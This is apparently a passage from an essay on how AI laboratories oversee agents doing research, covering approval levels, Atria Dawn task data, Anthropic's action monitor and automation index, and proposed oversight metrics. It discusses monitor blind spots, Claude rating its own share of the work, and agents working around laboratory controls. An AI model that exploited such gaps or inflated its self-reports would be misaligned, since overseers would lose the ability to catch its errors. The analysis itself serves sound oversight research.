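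On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, auto-approval moves the work from level 5 to level 6, so it goes ahead unless someone stops it.

The increase in interruptions may mean that experienced users supervise better. Someone who has to approve 200 mostly harmless commands will probably start approving them without reading. If she watches the agent's overall progress instead, she may have more attention for the few steps that matter, and experience should help her recognise them.

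But experienced users may also be checking less. Counting interruptions captures only the times a user noticed something, so it omits the harmful steps that users missed. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. They could then interrupt more often and still miss a larger share of the errors.

A firm can't tell which explanation is right by counting approvals and interruptions. It would have to measure what share of wrong actions users stop in time, for example by planting errors on purpose. Until then, it makes sense to auto-approve only actions that someone can easily undo. An agent can edit a copy of the code without asking, but should wait for permission before deleting a customer database.

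In practice, people may not choose the boundary so carefully. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper by the developers of a language model of that name, describes how they used AI agents to build it. Many of the researchers switched off requests for approval so that long runs wouldn't stall. By the paper's own account, convenience determined how much authority the agents had. Among 22 participants, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 between early August and early September 2026.

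AI agents still need human help with long tasks. *Atria Dawn* cites a report by OpenAI in which people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Because the figure covers only successful tasks, it doesn't show how often agents failed despite help or because nobody noticed they needed it. It also doesn't separate quick clarifications from interventions that kept a task from failing.

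In the records from Atria Dawn, participants described the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. People helped resolve 76% of these difficulties, agents recovered on their own from 23%, and 1% remained unresolved. People supplied missing context or clarified the requirements in 35.2% of cases, and diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%. They edited part of the work themselves in 3.2% and took over completely in 0.7%.

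A supervisor therefore rarely has to do the agent's work but often has to understand it well enough to say what is wrong. A firm comparing modes should count the time spent supervising as part of review time (*T_r* in the cost formulas). If an agent works for six hours and needs three 20-minute interventions, supervision takes an hour before anyone has read the result.

Software can also do some of the supervising. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the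 most urgent.

People could never examine a billion decisions, so monitoring like this is probably unavoidable. But the number of blocked actions doesn't show what share of dangerous actions the monitor stops. Anthropic could estimate that share by planting harmless violations and having people read a random sample of records as well as the 50 most urgent.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

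In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of an "R&D Automation Index", which applies Epoch AI's automation levels to its own AI research and development. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so in at least 64% of the work, Claude did large parts of a task under close human direction (AL3). None of the measured work had reached AL5.

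Anthropic based the index on internal work records, such as Slack messages and other documents, and had Claude rate them. Claude could rate far more work than people could by hand, but it was also judging its own contribution.

The ratings could be too high or too low. Work records show the code an agent produced but may not show that a researcher spent an afternoon deciding what it should do, in which case Claude would rate its own share of the work too high. If people stopped mentioning routine AI use because they took it for granted, the rating could be too low. And if Anthropic used a newer Claude model for the August ratings than for February's, the switch could account for part of the change.

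People could check the index by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. They should know the work well, because raters who rely only on the records may miss the same things Claude does. Publishing how often their ratings match Claude's would show outsiders how much to trust the 26%.

Surveying staff instead can overstate the gain from AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Programmers in METR's first trial wrongly believed that AI had saved them time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, also mentions the difficulty of getting calibrated answers from such surveys.

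The same review criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The absence of AL5 work is therefore not very reassuring by itself, because a laboratory could have a person approve every result and still move too fast for those approvals to be much of a check.

The index doesn't measure review, so two laboratories could both report 26% even if reviewers at one found most of the errors and reviewers at the other found almost none.

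### Who proposes, who chooses and who judges the result

Assigning a whole research task to one level also hides who made each decision. *Atria Dawn* distinguishes proposing an option from choosing one in 769 task records from 56 participants. AI proposed 64.6% of the methods and settings, but people made the final choice in 85.5% of cases. People also chose the goals or scope in 93.4% of cases and the acceptance criteria in 81.9%.

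This looks like AI-assisted work, although someone who always picks the agent's first proposal would also count as having made the final choice. The records don't show how many alternatives people considered or whether they could have recognised a bad one. The participants were also describing their own work and may have overstated their part in it.

The paper warns that researchers may eventually become reviewers who can only say "yes", because each choice rests on more agent work than one person can inspect. For a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks with usable answers, participants said they couldn't have done the work without AI. If they lacked the skills, and not only the time, they would probably struggle to review the results too.

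People can more easily let agents choose the steps when a reliable score shows whether the result is good. In an experiment Anthropic describes, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential that was recovered. Two researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so people still had to judge whether the method was useful elsewhere, despite the high score.

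Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research judgement in two case studies of open-ended research, with a less encouraging outcome. AI agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, and other experts might have been more lenient. Still, the cases show that an agent can complete all the technical work without producing a result that a specialist accepts.

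Another test by Anthropic suggests that an AI's advice on what to do next helps mainly when a person is on the wrong track. The company showed Claude models the work leading up to 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course. A separate Claude model, which was also shown how each session ended, judged whether the researcher's or the AI's next step was better. It picked the suggestion from the best model, Mythos Preview, 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, it picked the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

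If those rates held generally, the AI's suggestions would beat the researcher's choices more than half the time only if over two-thirds of her decisions were of the off-course kind. Because she doesn't know at the time which kind she is facing, it is safer to treat the suggestion as a second opinion and ask what evidence would decide between the two options. The judge was also a Claude model, so human experts might have preferred different steps.

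This suggests dividing the work in a research project by how well someone can check each part. An agent can run and improve experiments that have a trustworthy measure of success. A person should choose the question, approve the measure before the agent starts, and judge what the result means. That person also needs time to examine the experiments the agent dropped, because a report that includes only the successful ones can be misleadingly convincing.

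### What laboratories should disclose about review

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much people and their tools achieve. Automation can narrow the gap if researchers use the time they save to check results, or if agents keep detailed logs that make their work easier to inspect. It can widen the gap if agents produce more work, make more errors, or leave researchers with too little hands-on experience to recognise faults.

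If a laboratory publishes only the share of its work that is led by AI, outsiders get an idea of how much oversight it may need but not how much it has. Chan and colleagues propose several metrics that would help show how much oversight a laboratory achieves, and the table applies them to review.

| Metric | What a laboratory could report | Effort, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
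| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Which important decisions AI makes or influences, and who can overrule it | Among the easiest to start with |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI output, compared with the amount of output | Among the easiest to start with |
| AI permissions | What agents may do without asking a person | Among the easiest to start with |
| AI subversion incidents | Cases in which an AI worked around the laboratory's controls | Somewhat more |
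| Effectiveness of oversight | Errors that review missed, and why | The most |

The last metric matters most for deciding whether to trust a review and is the hardest to obtain. Review hours measure only the time people had to look. A laboratory can also report the share of changes reviewed by someone other than the author, how many of those reviews included a comment, and how many deliberately planted errors reviewers found in tests. It should report these figures separately for high-stakes work, because careful review of many minor changes could hide weak review of a few important ones.

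Laboratories have reasons to keep some of this confidential, since a list of agents' permissions could help an attacker and details of what speeds up research could help a competitor. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and publish totals for the whole industry. But an average across five laboratories could look acceptable even if one of them hardly reviewed its agents' work, so someone would still have to see the individual figures.

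AI laboratories can also use outside evaluators. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

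Laboratories have less reason to redact measurements of review, because the share of errors that reviewers catch reveals little about how models are trained. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). With that access, the evaluators could randomly sample agent work approved by reviewers, have independent experts check it, and publish the number of errors found.
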